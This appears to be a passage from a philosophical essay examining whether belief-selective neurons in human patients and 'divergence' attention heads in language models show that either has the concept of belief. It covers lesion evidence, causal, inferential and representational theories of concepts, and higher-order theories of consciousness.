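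In Jamba, which has no rotary embedding and is built largely from components not found in ordinary transformers, the average score rose slightly, from 62% to 63%. So these parameters are not a general requirement for theory of mind. In ordinary transformers, they seem to support the use of context, which theory-of-mind tasks and nearly all other tasks depend on. The large effect of a few parameters on theory-of-mind scores therefore doesn't show that they are specific to theory of mind.

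### Damage to the human brain

The neurons recorded in 2021 fired more informatively when patients answered correctly, but lapses of attention could explain this, and nobody has silenced the neurons to test whether performance depends on them. In people, the closest equivalent to an ablation is accidental brain damage.

*Preserved higher-order mentalising during strategic interactions after medial prefrontal cortex damage*, published in October 2026, compared 33 patients with damage to the medial prefrontal cortex, 16 patients with damage elsewhere and 73 healthy people. Each participant played 150 rounds of an inspection game as an employee, deciding whether to work or shirk while an employer decided whether to inspect. The employee earned 50 points for working when the employer inspected or for shirking when the employer didn't, and otherwise earned nothing. Participants thought they were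 playing against a person, but an algorithm made the employer's choices.

A simple player watches how often the employer inspects. A more sophisticated one also considers what the employer will come to expect after seeing the employee work or shirk. The researchers' model of a player combines the two. If P is the player's estimate of the probability that the employer won't inspect, it changes from one round to the next according to

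P(new) = P(old) + η δ₁ + κ δ₂.

Here δ₁ is the player's surprise at what the employer just did, and δ₂ is the adjustment for how the player's own last choice will have changed the employer's expectations. The weight κ therefore measures how much the player reasons about the employer's beliefs, and a player with κ = 0 learns only from what the employer does. Across all participants, those with a higher κ tended to earn more (r = 0.52).

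The three groups earned about the same and had similar values of κ. The data on κ were about nine times more probable if the groups were equal than if they differed. However, the patients with medial prefrontal damage took about 0.23 seconds longer over each choice than healthy people. The researchers attribute this to caution, since these patients seemed to need more evidence before choosing. Seventeen of the 33 had some damage on both sides of the brain, and their results alone were much the same.

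This is good evidence that people can play such a game well after damage to the region, but weaker evidence about whether performance depends on the recorded neurons. The average lesion in the medial prefrontal group was 2.3 cubic centimetres, so most of these patients still had much of the region. Most had suffered bleeding from a burst artery, and much of the damage was on the lower and inner surfaces of the frontal lobe, whereas the electrodes in the 2021 study passed through the ridge at the top. The researchers also looked for places where damage was associated with a lower κ and found none, but they counted any spot with damage in fewer than five patients as intact.

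The game also does not involve a false belief. A player could learn that the employer tends to stop inspecting after a few rounds of honest work, and use that pattern without thinking about what the employer believes. On average, the model with κ fitted the choices only slightly better than a model in which players repeat choices that were rewarded (306.3 versus 307.4, where lower is better). However, the patients did report trying to influence their opponent, which supports the researchers' interpretation.

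The same article describes a 2004 case with far more damage and tasks closer to the original ones. Bird and colleagues studied a patient who had extensive damage to the medial frontal lobes on both sides. She scored within the normal range on four of five theory-of-mind tasks, which used materials such as pictures, animations and stories. Her case refutes the claim that everyone needs an intact medial frontal cortex for all theory of mind, but it doesn't show what is typical. Other studies, most with 15 patients or fewer, have reported both impaired and preserved abilities.

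The cells may have contributed to performance before the injury even though performance was preserved afterward. All the patients in the 2026 study had lived with the damage for at least two years, long enough for other areas to take over. The information may also have been in more than one place from the start. Suppose the invented neurons, which fire twice on average after false-belief stories and once after true-belief stories, vary independently. A hundred of them would then identify the kind of story almost without error, and destroying fifty would still leave about 99.8% accuracy. Real neurons are not independent, but the example shows how a brain can use cells and still perform well without them.

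An impairment would also be ambiguous. About three quarters of the neurons in the 2021 sample did not distinguish true from false beliefs. A burst artery destroys such cells as well as the selective ones, and often damages fibres that connect distant areas. A patient who then misjudged what Tom thinks might instead have lost the ability to set aside their own knowledge or to remember the story.

Lesions are more informative when they impair one ability and spare another. AlKhamissi and colleagues cite studies of people with damage confined to the brain's language areas, whose language is severely impaired but whose theory of mind is largely intact. Theory of mind in those people doesn't depend on a working language system. No comparable finding shows that damage to the tissue the electrodes passed through affects reasoning about beliefs and reasoning about photographs differently.

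Other research suggests that disrupting the temporoparietal junction (TPJ) affects performance. In 2017, Hill and colleagues applied magnetic pulses through the scalp while healthy people played the inspection game. According to the 2026 article, their results identify the right TPJ as the core region for the kind of updating that κ measures. If so, the brain could work out Tom's belief elsewhere, and the frontal neurons could receive that information and use it to choose or check an answer.

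Surgeons could test the recorded area more directly during the same kind of operation. They would pass a weak current through it on some trials, without telling the patient which ones, while the patient answered questions about beliefs and photographs. If only the answers about beliefs got worse, the area would matter for beliefs in particular.

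## Do such units show that a system has the concept of belief?

To have a concept is to have whatever abilities or states one needs to think of something as a thing of that kind. A smoke alarm responds reliably to smoke, but nobody supposes that it has the concept of smoke. If the surgeons found that their current harmed only the answers about beliefs, they would know that the tissue helps people work out what Tom thinks. They would not know what the tissue contributes, or whether a model that depends on similar units can think of Tom's belief as a belief.

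Jamali, Williams and Cai write that both systems contain units that "directly respond to the perspective of others". Even without a theory of concepts, there is a difficulty with this. A belief-encoding unit separates false beliefs from true ones, but a true belief is just as much a belief as a false one. A unit that separates ripe apples from unripe ones may do the same for pears, so it can't be what makes a system think of apples as apples. Better candidates would respond to both true and false beliefs, and not to other things. The closest are the 42 neurons that distinguished questions about beliefs from questions about physical facts and, in models, the belief router, but neither is clearly specific to beliefs.

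Philosophers once assumed that having a concept means knowing its definition, for example that a bachelor is an unmarried man. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) notes that few such definitions have succeeded, and there is no agreed definition of belief. Later accounts use other criteria for having a concept, so different experiments are relevant to each.

### Information and the disjunction problem

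On the simplest causal account, a mental state means whatever reliably causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* compares this to the rings in a tree stump, which indicate the tree's age because each year's growth adds one. In 1981 Fred Dretske based a theory of this kind on information. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the usual mathematical definition of the information that two variables carry about each other:

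I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y).

H(X) is the uncertainty about X, and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. If true-belief and false-belief trials are equally common, there is one bit of uncertainty about which kind a trial is. The classifier for the 49 neurons is right 78% of the time, which leaves at most 0.76 bits, so the neurons carry at least 0.24 bits about whether Tom's belief is true. For Falcon, where the classifier is right 81% of the time, the same calculation gives at least 0.30 bits.

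Dretske's own definition is much stricter. A signal carries the information that something is so only if the signal makes it certain. The invented neuron that averages two spikes after false-belief stories and one after true-belief stories fails this test, because two or more spikes make a false belief only 69% likely. The strict definition also doesn't allow mistakes, since a signal can never carry false information. Looser definitions do, but then almost anything that correlates with Tom's belief qualifies. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) accordingly finds "no special barrier" to language models representing the world if representing something means carrying information about it.

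Deciding what a state is about is harder. Suppose a state in someone's brain becomes active when they see a dog, and also when they see a fox in bad light. Intuitively, the state means "dog" and the fox caused an error. But if a state means whatever causes it, this one could equally mean "dog or fox", and the person would have made no mistake. This is the disjunction problem, which Jerry Fodor made famous in 1984.

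The attention heads that Sahin and colleagues found are an unusually hard case, because many of the same heads respond when Alice's belief is out of date, when a photograph is, and when a program has copied a list. One common remedy is to count only the causes that operate in normal conditions, which excludes foxes in bad light. It excludes nothing here, since the prompts about photographs are clear and the heads help the model answer them correctly, which makes their response hard to call a false alarm. "This record is out of date" covers all three cases without an awkward "or", so on an informational account it is a better guess at what the heads mean than "this belief is false".

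It is still a guess, since "this record no longer receives updates" fits some of the results on code better. A third candidate is "false". Other researchers have argued that small language models learn a direction that separates true statements from false ones because it helps them predict text. Sahin and colleagues say their transfers between domains don't establish whether the heads use that direction.

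Fodor's own solution was to ask which response depends on the other. In his view, foxes trigger the "dog" state only because dogs do. If dogs stopped triggering it, foxes would stop too, but dogs would still trigger it if foxes stopped. Researchers could try something similar with a model by retraining it until the heads no longer distinguished false beliefs from true ones, then checking whether they still distinguished old photographs from current ones. They would then do the reverse with a fresh copy of the original model. If losing the response to beliefs also removed the response to photographs, but not the other way round, the heads would be primarily about beliefs. If losing either response also removed the other, "outdated record" would be the better description. Retraining is only a rough substitute, because Fodor's theory concerns the laws that connect things in the world with states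 of mind.

Dretske's solution was that a state means whatever it acquired the function of indicating, so its meaning depends on its history. For a model, the relevant history is its training, which outsiders can examine when a developer releases copies from many stages, as Pythia's did. The heads might become useful first for stories about people and only later for code, or the reverse. Sahin and colleagues did not examine when the heads develop. *Naturalizing Semantics* (1990), a dissertation on both philosophers, argues that neither solution succeeds, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that no solution is generally accepted.

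The case for the human neurons is stronger on this account, because the classifier trained on beliefs performed at chance on photographs. However, some of these neurons individually responded to photographs too, so it matters whether meaning belongs to a single cell or to a pattern across many. Mallory argues in *Formats of representation in large language models* that an artificial network may contain several kinds of carriers of meaning at once. If the same is true of brains, a neuron that responds to both beliefs and photographs can be ambiguous even though the pattern it belongs to is not.

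Both studies face the problem that no belief caused any of the activity. Tom doesn't exist, and the patients and models were responding to sentences about him. The encyclopedia describes a similar case in which the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" makes someone think of dogs when no dog is present. A causal theory has to explain why the thought is about dogs and not about the question. The patients' neurons may also respond to the beliefs of real people, though the recordings did not test this. But a model trained only on text is connected to real beliefs only through the people who wrote the text.

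Fodor would not have accepted selectivity as evidence of a concept in any case. In *Having Concepts*, he argues that having a concept consists in being able to think about the things it applies to "as such", rather than in telling them apart from other things or recognising certain inferences. Selectivity is a way of telling things apart, so even a unit that responded to all beliefs and nothing else would not be enough for him.

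### What follows from "Tom believes"

Many philosophers hold the view that Fodor attacked. According to PhilPapers' *inferential theories of concepts*, these theories define a concept by its connections with other concepts, so that PLUS is whatever plays the right role in reasoning about addition. Only a few inferences matter in local versions of the view, while many or all of them matter in holistic versions. Holistic versions make it hard to see how two people, let alone a person and a model, could share a concept.

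Christopher Peacocke developed a well-known version of this approach. Ludwig, in a review of Peacocke's book, describes it as a framework for analysing each concept in terms of its possession conditions, which are what a thinker needs in order to have the concept. Peacocke's simplest example is "and". To have this concept, a thinker must find it compelling, without further argument, that "p and q" follows from p together with q, and that p and q each follow from "p and q". The thinker must also accept these steps because of their form, so someone who had only memorised a list of examples would not have the concept.

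To have the concept of belief, a system must plausibly grasp at least three things about inference. "Tom believes the jar is on the table" does not imply that the jar is there. If Tom saw the jar go into the cupboard, we can normally conclude that he believes it is there. We can also predict what Tom will do from what he believes and wants.

Good models now make the first two inferences in simple stories. False-belief tasks test the first directly, and when Steele and colleagues changed which painter Carol had seen, the models' answers about her belief nearly always changed to match. Some models needed worked examples first, but these used different verbs and sentence patterns from the test prompts, so the models could not succeed by applying a copying rule learned from them. Models still get the second inference wrong in unusual settings, such as a cupboard with glass doors.

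Steele and colleagues did not test the third inference, from belief to action, but the stories of Sahin and colleagues do involve it. In one, Jennifer is shopping for a scarf for Alice and doesn't know that Alice has dyed her hair violet. A sales assistant asks about Alice's hair, and the model has to predict what Jennifer will say. However, Jennifer wants to answer correctly, just as the other Alice wants to find the food truck. When the desire never varies, the model can name the colour or place in the character's belief without combining that belief with a desire.

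Stories about someone who wants to avoid something would distinguish the two. Suppose the jar contains peanuts, and Tom, who is allergic to them, will sit wherever he thinks the jar isn't.

| What Tom wants | He missed the move and thinks the jar is on the table | He watched the move and knows it is in the cupboard |
|---|---|---|
| To get the jar | Goes to the table | Goes to the cupboard |
| To avoid the jar | Goes to the cupboard | Goes to the table |

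Patching a model's divergence heads from "missed the move" to "watched the move" should shift its answer towards "cupboard" in the first row and towards "table" in the second. If the patch shifted both answers towards "cupboard", the heads would only be helping to choose a place to name. The equivalent test in the patients would check whether neurons that respond to Tom's false belief do so regardless of what he wants. The window stories already show that the neurons' activity depends on what Tom has seen, which fits the second inference.

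On an inferential account, a system's answers matter more than its units because they show which inferences it draws, though units can help show why it draws them. A model that had memorised the plots of false-belief tests might answer correctly for the wrong reason, and would then fail Peacocke's condition. Sahin and colleagues argue that memorised plots would leave machinery tied to the conventions of such stories, whereas the heads they found also work on Python lists. This finding slightly strengthens the inferential case for a concept of belief, although it weakens the informational case.

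### Changing one part of the thought

Gareth Evans's Generality Constraint (1982) requires that someone who can think that a is F can also think that a is G, for any property G they have a concept of, and that b is F, for any b they can think about. Shea (2024), in *Concepts*, similarly describes concepts as recombinable elements of conscious thought, so that someone who thinks "birds fly" can use the concept of birds in other thoughts. The entry on concepts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the usual reason for expecting concepts to recombine in this way. If the content of a thought depends on its parts and their arrangement, a limited stock of concepts can produce an unlimited number of thoughts.

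Thoughts about beliefs have several parts. In an example from Leslie (1994), a two-year-old sees her mother talking to a banana and understands that her mother pretends, of the banana, that it is a telephone. This thought has a person, an attitude, an object and a content. The thought that Tom believes, of the jar, that it is on the table has the same form. Someone who satisfies the Generality Constraint can replace any of these parts and think that Mary believes this of the jar, that Tom hopes it, that he believes it of the spoon, or that he believes the jar is in the cupboard.

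The lookback experiments give some evidence of separate parts for the person and the content, since the model labels characters and drinks separately and can match them in new combinations. There is much less evidence of a separate part for the attitude, because none of these experiments changes a belief into a hope while keeping the person and the content the same. Sahin and colleagues also point out that, with only two possible answers, their divergence signal could be a pointer to Alice's stored information or could just bias later heads towards one of two places. They suggest using three or more places, or giving Alice and Bob different stored values.

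In a direct test, researchers would use stories about Tom to find the direction that changes a model's answer from what he believes to what he hopes. They would then apply it to stories about Mary and a different object. If it worked only for the original person and object, the model would seem to store whole thoughts rather than parts it can recombine.

A classifier trained on other people's beliefs did no better than chance on the patients' own imagined ones. Jamali and colleagues take this as evidence of specificity, but it also makes it harder to argue that the neurons supply the concept of belief. Under the Generality Constraint, anyone who can think "Tom believes it" should be able to think "I believe it", with "believe" meaning the same in both. If these neurons supplied that shared meaning, one would expect something in their activity to carry over from other people's beliefs to the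 patients' own. The classifier only separated true beliefs from false ones, so it could have missed a signal for belief as such. Still, the more exclusively the neurons respond to other people's beliefs, the less of the patients' concept of belief they can supply.

### Understanding that a belief can be wrong

The psychologist Josef Perner instead holds that children have the concept of belief once they understand that a belief is a representation, which presents the world as being a certain way and may be wrong. Because this understanding applies to representations in general, he expects children to solve equivalent puzzles about beliefs, pictures and words at about the same time.

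On this account, the evidence against a model having the concept of belief is that the heads it uses for beliefs also respond to old photographs and copied lists, which contain no mistake. Using the same heads for beliefs and other representations doesn't in itself count against the model, because some of those representations, like the misdirected sign in Iao and Leekam's experiment, do contain a mistake.

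| What a unit might respond to | False belief | Sign pointing the wrong way | Old photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| False beliefs only | Yes | No | No |
| Anything that is wrong about the present | Yes | Yes | No |
| Any outdated record | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The divergence heads fit the last row. The pattern across the neurons fits either of the first two rows, and testing the neurons with stories about signs would show which one is right.

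Researchers could also use stories about minds alone to test whether a unit marks error or missed events. In one story, Tom correctly remembers that the jar was on the table this morning, but it has moved since. In another, someone moves the jar to the cupboard and puts it back before Tom returns, so he has missed two moves but his belief is still true. In both cases, a unit that marks error should respond as it does to an ordinary true belief, while a unit that marks missed events should respond as it does to a false one.

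Even a unit that passed these tests would show only part of what Perner requires, which is that a thinker understand that Tom's belief is about where the jar is now but represents the jar as being somewhere else. A stock-keeping program could flag a mismatch between two entries without treating either as a claim about the shelf.

Alan Leslie (2000) disputes the requirement itself, arguing that having the concept of belief doesn't consist in having ideas about what makes beliefs false. He treats those ideas as opinions that people acquire, as they do opinions about ghosts or the heavenly bodies. Leslie (1994) proposed that people are born with a mechanism specialised for understanding agents, and that it builds the four-part thoughts about Mother and the banana. Neurons that carry different signals for beliefs and photographs fit this idea more easily than the model's shared heads do. But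 Leslie's theory is about how people come to have the concept, so it doesn't imply that a system without this mechanism lacks the concept.

### Standards for representation in networks

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, draws three criteria from the philosophy of cognitive science that are more practical than these theories, which were not designed for studying the internals of a language model. In one of her invented examples, the language model BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that BERT mistook "waltzes" for a verb. This explanation makes sense only if something in BERT represents parts of speech and can get them wrong. For a pattern of activity to represent a property, Harding therefore requires that the pattern carry information about the property, that the system use this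 information in its task, and that the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property.

| Evidence | Information | Use | Misrepresentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients' neurons | Yes | Not tested | Unclear |
| Coordinates in the 2023 study | Yes | Not tested | Not tested |
| Divergence heads | Yes | Yes | Partly tested |

The patients' errors are relevant to the last column. If a patient answered wrongly because the neurons signalled a true belief when Tom's was false, the classifier should be wrong on that trial too. The classifier was right on 72% of correctly answered trials, so if reversed signals caused every wrong answer, it should have been right on only about 28% of the wrongly answered ones. It was right on 56%. The signal may therefore have been mostly missing when patients answered wrongly, as we would expect if they had stopped listening. It may also have been reversed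 on about a third of the wrong answers and normal on the rest.

Steering the divergence heads shows that a wrong signal can lead the model to a wrong answer. This is close to what Harding has in mind, but the researchers introduced the wrong signal themselves. Her "correct" intervention could be adapted to study the model's own mistakes. Researchers would collect stories that the model gets wrong without steering, find those in which the heads signal the wrong status, and correct the signal. If the answers then became right, misrepresentation would explain those mistakes.

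Yetman offers four conditions that are together sufficient for representation, and misrepresentation is not among them. The system must be able to exploit the information, and doing so must enable robust behaviour, which survives small changes in the circumstances. The behaviour need not succeed. Someone who always holds a map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, but they are still using a map. The state must also help cause the behaviour, which excludes information that is present but has no effect on it, such as what the map reveals about the printer's ink. The coordinates from 2023 could also be present without affecting behaviour.

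Neither set of criteria settles whether a system has a concept. Harding's criteria apply only to representations in parts of a system, not to thoughts that belong to the whole system. Yetman argues that such representations drive some of what language models do, so the models are not just looking up memorised text. But Yetman takes no position on whether these representations are concepts, or whether they are about the world or only about features of the text.

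In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) ask when a model has beliefs of its own, which is a different question from whether it has the concept of belief. They look for something inside the model that marks which sentences it treats as true. Readings of this mark should be accurate on questions where the model is likely to know the answer, and coherent across rewordings and logical combinations of sentences. The mark should also work uniformly across subjects, and the model should use it to decide what to write. A model could meet these standards and still lack the concept of belief, just as a dog may believe that its bowl is full without ever thinking about anybody's beliefs.

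The mistakes Herrmann and Levinstein found in earlier work are also relevant to studies of other people's beliefs. One team's classifiers seemed to detect whether a model took a statement to be true, but adding common facts containing "not" reduced their accuracy from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. A classifier for Tom's belief should likewise stay accurate when "Tom thinks the jar is on the table" is changed to "Tom doesn't think the jar is in the cupboard". Uniformity is also in doubt for attributed beliefs, since the lookback labels used a substantially different part of the vector in a second set of stories. Coherence needs more care, because a model's record of a character can be coherent even when the character's beliefs contradict one another.

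Herrmann and Levinstein also face a practical version of the disjunction problem. Their method needs settled facts, and settled facts tend to be widely believed. A classifier meant to find what the model takes to be true might instead find what the model takes most Westerners to believe, which is an attributed belief.

### The parity argument

If selective units don't show that a model has the concept of belief, then selective neurons don't show that people have it either, because the two are nearly the same kind of evidence. The evidence from neurons is slightly stronger, because they passed a photograph control that was never applied to the 2023 coordinates. But passing that control doesn't establish the inferences or recombinations that other accounts of having a concept require.

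The evidence that people have the concept of belief comes from what they do and infer, not from recordings of 49 neurons. People keep secrets, clear up misunderstandings and can explain why Tom will look in the wrong place. Jamali and colleagues took this ability for granted and set out to learn how the brain supports it. The evidence for it would stand even if their recordings turned out to be mistaken.

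Defenders of the models can reply that their case should rest on the same kinds of evidence. GPT-5 answers standard false-belief questions almost perfectly, justifies its answers, and can often arrange events so that someone ends up with a false belief. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a dilemma that Michal Kosinski raised when earlier models began to pass the tests. Either the tests are valid and the models have theory of mind, or the models lack it and psychologists must re-examine and perhaps discard the tests.

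One reply is that a test can be valid for people but not for machines. A child who passes has not read thousands of versions of the task, as a language model may have. Hu and colleagues imagine a robot that passes the mirror test without recognising anything. Tomer Ullman argued in 2023 that researchers should start out sceptical about machines and give unusual failures more weight than average success. *Towards properly implementing Theory of Mind in AI systems* (2025) lists the claim that machine-learned systems have a theory of mind as one of four misconceptions, mainly because models did worse once researchers changed the familiar tests. It still calls the claim "not an unreasonable" one, because language and theory of mind are closely tied in human development.

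The training-data objection is weaker against newly generated tasks, such as those in which GPT-5 had to plan who would see what. Some failures also have little to do with beliefs. *Understanding Large Language Models* suggests that theory of mind can take different forms, and that a model that learned only from language has never seen a transparent bag. Someone who had never seen glass might misjudge what Tom can see and still have the concept of belief. But a lack of visual experience can't explain every failure, especially as many current models also process images.

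Psychologists don't agree on a standard for people either. Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon studied where infants look and concluded that infants "already possess a representational theory of mind". Moll, Ni and Stekeler (2023) note that many such studies have failed to replicate, and that psychologists who think the concept of belief arrives at age four or five demand much stricter evidence. So a critic who holds models to a strict standard should be ready to deny the concept to younger children on the same grounds.

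The parity argument also limits what a shared mechanism can prove. Suppose researchers found human neurons that responded alike to false beliefs, old photographs and misdirected signs. Nobody would conclude that people lack the concept of belief, so shared heads can't by themselves show that a model lacks it. A shortcut that works in the test stories but fails elsewhere would be stronger evidence that the model lacks the concept. Sahin and colleagues leave that possibility open, and say that their results "do not establish whether the models also perform mentalizing".

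### Philosophers for and against

Philosophers writing recently disagree mainly about how much weight to give a system's inner workings. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever take the boldest position in *Going Whole Hog* (2025), arguing that systems like ChatGPT understand language and have beliefs, desires and intentions. They start from the systems' observable behavior and reject arguments that begin with low-level details of computation. On this approach, there is good reason to say that a model has the concept of belief if it explains and predicts people's actions by their beliefs, even if the same attention heads turn out to handle both beliefs and photographs.

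*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) is more cautious. It examines two arguments that models have no minds. The first is that their human-like behaviour breaks down when circumstances change, and the second is that this behaviour can be explained without mentioning mental states. The paper concludes that neither argument is decisive, and that people may provisionally credit models with states such as beliefs and desires if these are understood in undemanding terms. The failures on altered stories are the kind of evidence used in the first argument. The divergence heads could support the second, but only if detecting an outdated record is an alternative to working out what Alice believes, and it may instead be how the model works this out.

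On the other side, Yetman describes critics whom no amount of success would persuade, because they think models achieve it in a way that is incompatible with real cognition. Some regard the models as little more than look-up tables, which is hard to reconcile with heads that carry the same signal across stories, photographs and code. Others argue that a model only predicts text. Herrmann and Levinstein answer that one can't infer how a system works from the goal of its training. Evolution selected people for reproductive success, yet they came to track the truth about many things. Similarly, a model might keep track of characters' beliefs because this helps it predict what comes next in a story.

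A narrower objection, which is harder to answer, is that a model could keep accurate records of who has seen what and use them to predict where people will look, without treating those records as something that is supposed to match the world. This distinction matters in Perner's account, and none of the experiments on units has tested it.

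## Would they supply the concept that higher-order theories of consciousness require?

The abstract of the 2023 paper describes theory of mind as "related to our conscious mind". Jamali, Williams and Cai don't explain the connection, but they cite two articles by psychologists, one on self-consciousness in autism and one on how much theory of mind a person needs to be consciously aware. The remark would have a definite meaning under higher-order theories of consciousness, which hold that a mental state is conscious only if the person is aware of being in it. In the best-known version, this awareness is a thought, and a person needs a concept of the state to have that thought.

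### Thoughts about one's own states

People can see things without seeing them consciously. In blindsight, people with damage to the visual cortex say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet they guess accurately whether an X or an O is there. Rosenthal (2026), in *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness*, explains what their seeing lacks using the "transitivity principle", which holds that a state is conscious only if one is in some way aware of being in it. He argues that this awareness consists of a thought that one is in the state.

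Suppose you see a jar in the cupboard. If you also have the thought "I am seeing a jar", your seeing is conscious. Without that thought you might still reach for the jar, but your seeing would be unconscious. This thought is usually unconscious, which prevents an infinite regress. It becomes conscious only when you have a further thought about it, as people do when they deliberately examine their own experience.

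A thought consists of concepts, so the thought "I am seeing a jar" requires some concept of seeing. Rosenthal supports the role of concepts with wine tasting, where learning new concepts changes how the wine tastes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness*, by Peter Carruthers and Rocco Gennaro (2026), gives an opponent's reply that "oaky" is a concept of a property of the wine, not of the drinker's experience, so the example may not be evidence about higher-order thoughts.

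The required concept also depends on the mental state. A conscious belief requires a concept of belief or of thinking, while a conscious headache requires a concept of pain. So even if belief-encoding units supplied the whole concept of belief, they would help to explain only conscious beliefs, not the conscious experiences of colour, sound and pain that philosophers find hardest to explain.

### The objection from infants and animals

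If conscious pain requires the thought "I am in pain", a creature with no concept of pain has no conscious pain. That seems to rule out conscious pain in most animals and young infants. Researchers dispute whether even chimpanzees can think about experiences as such. Yet Passos-Ferreira (2026) notes in *Infant Consciousness* that many people believe infants have at least a minimal form of experience, made up of feelings and sensations. Philosophers disagree about how much such convictions should count against a theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Consciousness* contrasts John Searle, who trusted the everyday view that dogs are conscious over philosophical doubts, with Carruthers, who in 1989 put more trust in his own arguments.

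The usual reply is that very simple concepts are enough. Gennaro suggested in 1996 that an animal might need only the thought "this is different from that", about its experiences of red and green. But the same thought could be about a red thing and a green thing, and it is hard to say what would make it about experiences unless the animal has a concept of experience. In 2004 he proposed the concept of seeing green. A simple version of this concept applies to anyone whose eyes point at something green, but it doesn't involve a mental state. Gennaro later cited behaviour such as scrub jays hiding their food again if another bird has watched them. A jay could do this by tracking where the other bird's eyes were pointing, so the evidence doesn't remove the difficulty.

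Rosenthal (2025), in *Dennett, nonhuman animals, and consciousness*, explains sensations and thoughts separately. Infants have to learn which sights go with which sounds, such as their mother's face with her voice. No single sense can represent this connection, so the infant must represent it in a primitive thought, which Rosenthal takes to be about the sensations. If so, infants and many animals have conscious sensations without any concept of belief.

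Rosenthal considers the objection that the infant connects only a face and a voice, not its sensations of them. He replies that the infant has access to the face and the voice only through those sensations. This is not convincing, because one can have access to something through a sensation without thinking about the sensation, just as a person can see a jar through glasses without thinking about the glasses.

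In Rosenthal's account of conscious thoughts, children first learn to ascribe thoughts to other people. They hear adults describe what people think, and begin to ascribe thoughts to others on the basis of behaviour and context. Adults also ascribe thoughts to the child, who learns to ascribe them to itself. The child then discovers that whenever it is inclined to say "the jar is in the cupboard", it can also say "I think the jar is in the cupboard". With practice, it becomes aware of its thoughts without observing its own behaviour. Rosenthal concludes that infants and animals without language probably have conscious perceptions but no conscious thoughts. On this account, a concept of other people's beliefs is a step towards conscious belief, but the child still has to learn to apply that concept to itself.

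In Carruthers's earlier version of the theory, from the 1990s, a state is conscious if it is available to cause a higher-order thought, even if that thought never occurs. The theory therefore need not assume that someone looking down on a city has a separate thought about every car and tree they consciously see. This version also gives theory of mind a larger role, because Carruthers held that what a state represents depends partly on the systems that use it. On his view, a perception of green also comes to represent "seeming green" because a theory-of-mind system is ready to interpret it that way.

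He compared this with a device for blind people that turns a camera's picture into patterns of touch on the back or tongue. At first, users feel only tickling. Once they learn to control the camera, they perceive objects moving in space, although the device stimulates the skin just as before.

The dispositional version is a poor answer to the objection about infants, because a creature that can't form the thought "I am seeing green" can't be disposed to form it either. Rosenthal also objects that a disposition to have a thought doesn't make anyone aware of anything. Carruthers has since given up higher-order theories.

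### What the theory requires beyond a concept of others' beliefs

Someone can have the concept of belief and use it only for other people. On Rosenthal's theory, the thought that makes a belief conscious must be about oneself and about a state one is in now, and it must not seem to come from an inference.

| Thought | About oneself? | About a present state? | Without conscious inference? |
|---|---|---|---|
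| Tom thinks the jar is on the table, because he missed the move | No | Yes | No |
| This morning I thought the jar was on the table | Yes | No | Yes |
| I keep going to the cupboard, so I must think the jar is there | Yes | Yes | No |
| I think the jar is in the cupboard | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the thought in the last row would make a belief conscious. The condition about inference excludes cases like a patient who works out in therapy that they want to kill their boss. They may be sure they have this desire and still not feel it. But Rosenthal rules out only conscious inference. If someone unconsciously notices the spring in their step and unconsciously concludes that they are cheerful, he counts their cheerfulness as conscious.

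Another mismatch is that belief-encoding units distinguish true beliefs from false ones. Thoughts about one's own present beliefs never require this distinction, because people can't regard a belief they now hold as false.

### What the two studies tested

The 2023 study included no questions about a model's own states, and the later studies that compared "self" with "other" didn't test whether models were aware of their own states.

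Rosenthal's theory might be easier for a model to satisfy in one respect, because he thinks the higher-order thought can be enough for consciousness even when the state it describes is absent. His example is dental patients whose nerves are dead but who believe they feel pain, apparently because of fear and the vibration of the drill. He holds that their pain is conscious. A critic could say that they are vividly imagining pain instead, and Ned Block objects that merely thinking one is in pain should not feel as awful as pain does. But even if Rosenthal is right, a model that writes "I am in pain" need not have the thought, because it may only be continuing a text in a familiar way.

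The 2021 study came closer to testing what the theory requires. Some trials included a question about the patient's own present belief, "Where do you think the jar is?" But a patient can answer "in the cupboard" by thinking only about the jar, and Jamali and colleagues do not report decoding these questions separately. The trials about imagined mistakes concerned the patients themselves, but the patients were not actually in the imagined state and had to work out the answer from the story.

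Comparing true-belief with false-belief trials also can't show what makes a state conscious. The patients were awake and presumably heard the question consciously in both kinds of trial, so a neuron that helped to make their hearing conscious should have been equally active in both. A suitable experiment would vary awareness while keeping performance the same. Hakwan Lau and Richard Passingham did this for vision in 2006. People identified what they were shown equally well in two conditions but reported seeing less in one of them. Activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer side of the frontal lobe, was higher in the condition where they reported seeing more.

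Rosenthal cites that finding as support and expects higher-order thoughts to occur in the prefrontal cortex. The electrodes in the 2021 study were also in the frontal lobe, but this is only weak evidence of a connection because the region has many functions. Opponents point out that people still have conscious experiences after extensive prefrontal damage, even after lobotomies. Gennaro thinks that many higher-order thoughts may occur elsewhere, partly because research on theory of mind links thinking about mental states to other areas, including the right temporoparietal junction.

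### Is self-knowledge mindreading turned on oneself?

The neurons that carried information about other people's beliefs did not carry information about the patients' own imagined mistakes. This seems to conflict with a view that Carruthers (2009) defends in *How we know our own minds*.

Carruthers compares four accounts of how mindreading, the attribution of mental states to others, relates to knowledge of one's own mind. Three of them say that people can introspect their own attitudes, such as beliefs and desires. Carruthers argues instead that we know our own attitudes by turning our mindreading abilities on ourselves, although we can introspect perceptions and mental images. On this view, you know that you think the jar is in the cupboard by interpreting yourself, much as you interpret Tom, but with your own perceptions and images as extra evidence.

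Imagined false beliefs are a poor test of whether people use the same ability for their own beliefs and for Tom's. If they do, one might expect the same neurons to distinguish true from false beliefs in both cases. But the patients had no real belief about a jar in an imaginary kitchen, so they had none to introspect. They had to work out what they would expect if they had left before the jar fell, much as they worked out what Tom would expect. Someone who thinks that people introspect their real beliefs can accept this, so the result does not favour introspection over Carruthers's view.

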